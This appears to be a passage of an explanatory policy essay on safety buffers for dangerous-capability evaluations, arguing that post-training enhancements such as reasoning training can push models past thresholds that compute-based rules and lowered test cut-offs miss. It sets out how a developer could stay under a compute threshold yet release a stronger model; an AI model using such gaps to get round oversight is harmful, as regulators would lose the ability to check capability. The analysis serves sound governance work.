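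A lower bound is a cautious basis for claiming that AI has improved, because the true figure can only make the claim stronger. Using it to set a safety buffer is reckless, since any gain above the bound reduces the margin, so a regulator needs an upper bound. That requires a larger pretrained model that still scores above the enhanced one, and none exists for the best reasoning models. Statistical methods don't solve the problem, because a valid confidence interval for an extrapolated gain may have no upper limit.

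A buffer can be set without converting gains into compute. Davidson and colleagues define theirs by test results, and suggest lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model must pass. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. Evaluators can measure these quantities directly, without a baseline curve.

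The buffer still has to be large enough to cover later gains. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o, solved 74.4%. If the AIME had tested a dangerous skill, with 50% as the danger threshold, lowering the threshold to 25% would not have flagged GPT-4o. Months later, OpenAI released o1, which scored about three times the lowered threshold.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a ceiling on the total improvement from any combination of enhancements, which would give policymakers the upper bound they lack. In the meantime, they argue, a developer can use a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and cuts off risky enhancements. This works only while the developer controls access, because once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can add reasoning training or tools, and the developer can't withdraw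 the model.

Rules based on training compute have a similar gap. A regulator that watches for very large training runs would not notice an enhancement that uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Even reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the early reasoning models. A developer could stay just below a compute threshold and still release a model that performs like an unenhanced model well above it. Nobody can yet put an upper bound on this compute-equivalent gain.
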